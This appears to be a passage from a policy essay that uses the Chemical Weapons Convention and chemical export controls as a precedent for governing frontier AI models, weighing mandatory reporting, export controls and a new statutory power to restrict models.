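Governments have used both reporting duties and export controls for chemicals since the 1990s. The export controls came first. In 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used nerve agents and sulfur mustard in its war with Iran, and Iraq had bought some of the ingredients through legal trade (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Fact Sheet*, 2023). Several countries responded with export controls, which they now coordinate through the Australia Group. The group has 42 member countries plus the EU, but each member still makes its own licensing decisions (Australia Group, 2026).

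The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, added declarations and inspections. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 has the most dangerous, such as sarin and ricin, and Schedule 3 has chemicals with large commercial uses, such as phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics. Rautenbach and Kumar's *Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that the trade rules get looser from one schedule to the next. Countries can't send Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals to states outside the treaty, but they can send Schedule 3 chemicals if the receiving state certifies the use.

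In the United States, BIS handles both export licences and declarations. According to its *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* page, companies that deal with more than certain quantities of chemicals declare what they did last year and what they expect to do next year, and larger sites can be inspected.

Both regimes apply when someone exports a Schedule 1 chemical. Suppose an American laboratory wants to send two grams of ricin to a research institute in Germany on 1 June 2027. Under BIS's *Part 745*, it must notify BIS of the quantity, purpose and recipient by 17 April, 45 days ahead. The US government then has until 2 May to notify the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty. The laboratory also needs an export licence, which the rules require even after it has notified BIS. The following February, it reports the shipment again in a yearly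 summary. A government could treat model weights the same way, requiring both notice of a transfer and a separate licence to make it.

The chemical regime also shows how unreliable honest reports can be. Exporting and importing countries both declare their trade, so the OPCW can compare their figures. For 2023, OPCW (2025) found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold, or 70%. The likely causes listed by Rautenbach and Kumar are mostly mundane, including clerical errors, different ways of counting mixtures, and goods that left in December and arrived in January. In 2024 inspectors visited 200 industrial sites, about 4% of those open to inspection. After 108 of the visits, they recommended adding information to the declarations.

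A dishonest report is much harder to correct, even in a regime with inspectors. Syria has amended its original chemical weapons declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and work on six chemical agents that it had left out. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 problems that the OPCW had raised were still unresolved.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, until defectors exposed it. The paper concludes that verification is essential. Nobody has to check California's quarterly summaries, so they are closer to the biological treaty than to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors.

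The analogy with chemicals has limits. Ricin has a registry number, can be weighed and stays equally poisonous from year to year, whereas a model's abilities depend on how testers prompt it, what tools it has and how someone has fine-tuned it. *The Closing Window* notes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, which makes it hard to turn a score into a level of risk. The treaty's members didn't change their lists of chemicals until 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect, and AI officials would need to make changes in less than two years.

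A government could check reports of chip sales by comparing the seller's with the buyer's. This would not work for a training run, which only the developer and perhaps its cloud company can see.

The chemical precedent is weakest on whether companies will fear disclosure. A company that declares 50 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical doesn't bring a new export control on itself, because a public list already settles which chemicals need a licence. An AI developer's report could be the reason a new control is imposed. The precedent therefore shows that one agency can run both systems for decades, but it is very little help in predicting whether Fernhill would hide a bad test result. It does suggest first publishing a list of which models need a licence, as far as anyone can write one.

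### Reporting, controls or a new power

People who would rely mainly on reporting can argue that if experts can't yet say which test score makes a model too dangerous, officials who restrict models will often restrict the wrong ones. An unnecessary report takes Fernhill a few days' work, while an unnecessary ban could cost it a large part of its revenue. Reports also cover risks that arise at home, and over several years they would give officials the evidence to set better rules. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States can regulate AI at home without stifling competition.

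Somebody has to be able to act on a report. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, can't impose sanctions, but it can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, which can. A California official who read about a serious danger in a quarterly summary would have no equivalent body to refer it to. The attorney general could sue, but under laws that weren't written for this purpose, and a lawsuit takes months.

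The case for relying on export controls is that they can act quickly and reach developers who will never file a report. A laboratory in a hostile country won't send California a summary, but it does need chips. Iraq could buy some of the ingredients for its weapons without deceiving anyone because the sales were legal at the time. Export controls also already exist, backed by licensing staff and criminal penalties. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that export law has always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is just the kind of dual-use capability the law is meant for.

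This argument is convincing for chips and fairly convincing for weights that a company has kept private. It is much less convincing for a model that Fernhill runs only in Virginia, because the danger is in the same country as the officials.

Congress could deal with that danger directly by creating a separate power to restrict models. Such a power could cover internal use and stop Fernhill from publishing weights. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act are one version. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power of this kind, writing that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. Rozenshtein, who quotes this, notes that Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* likewise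 favours oversight that others can review, and calls export-control authority the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation before agencies could require approval for models. They think such a requirement would probably survive a free-speech challenge if it came with proper procedures, even if a court decided that the First Amendment protects AI development. They are more worried about delay, since federal agencies can take years to write rules and developers release new models every few months. Congress could reduce the delay by putting the main standard and the deadlines in the statute.

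There are two good arguments against the new power. A future administration could use it to punish a company it disliked, and a 45-day suspension could do great damage even if a judge later overturned it. The power would also give developers another reason not to look too hard for problems. But officials showed in June that they would take a model offline without such a law, so a power that requires written reasons, has a time limit and allows review by a judge seems safer for developers than the one the government has been using. The new power would do nothing about a laboratory in Shenzhen, for which Washington would still need its chip controls.
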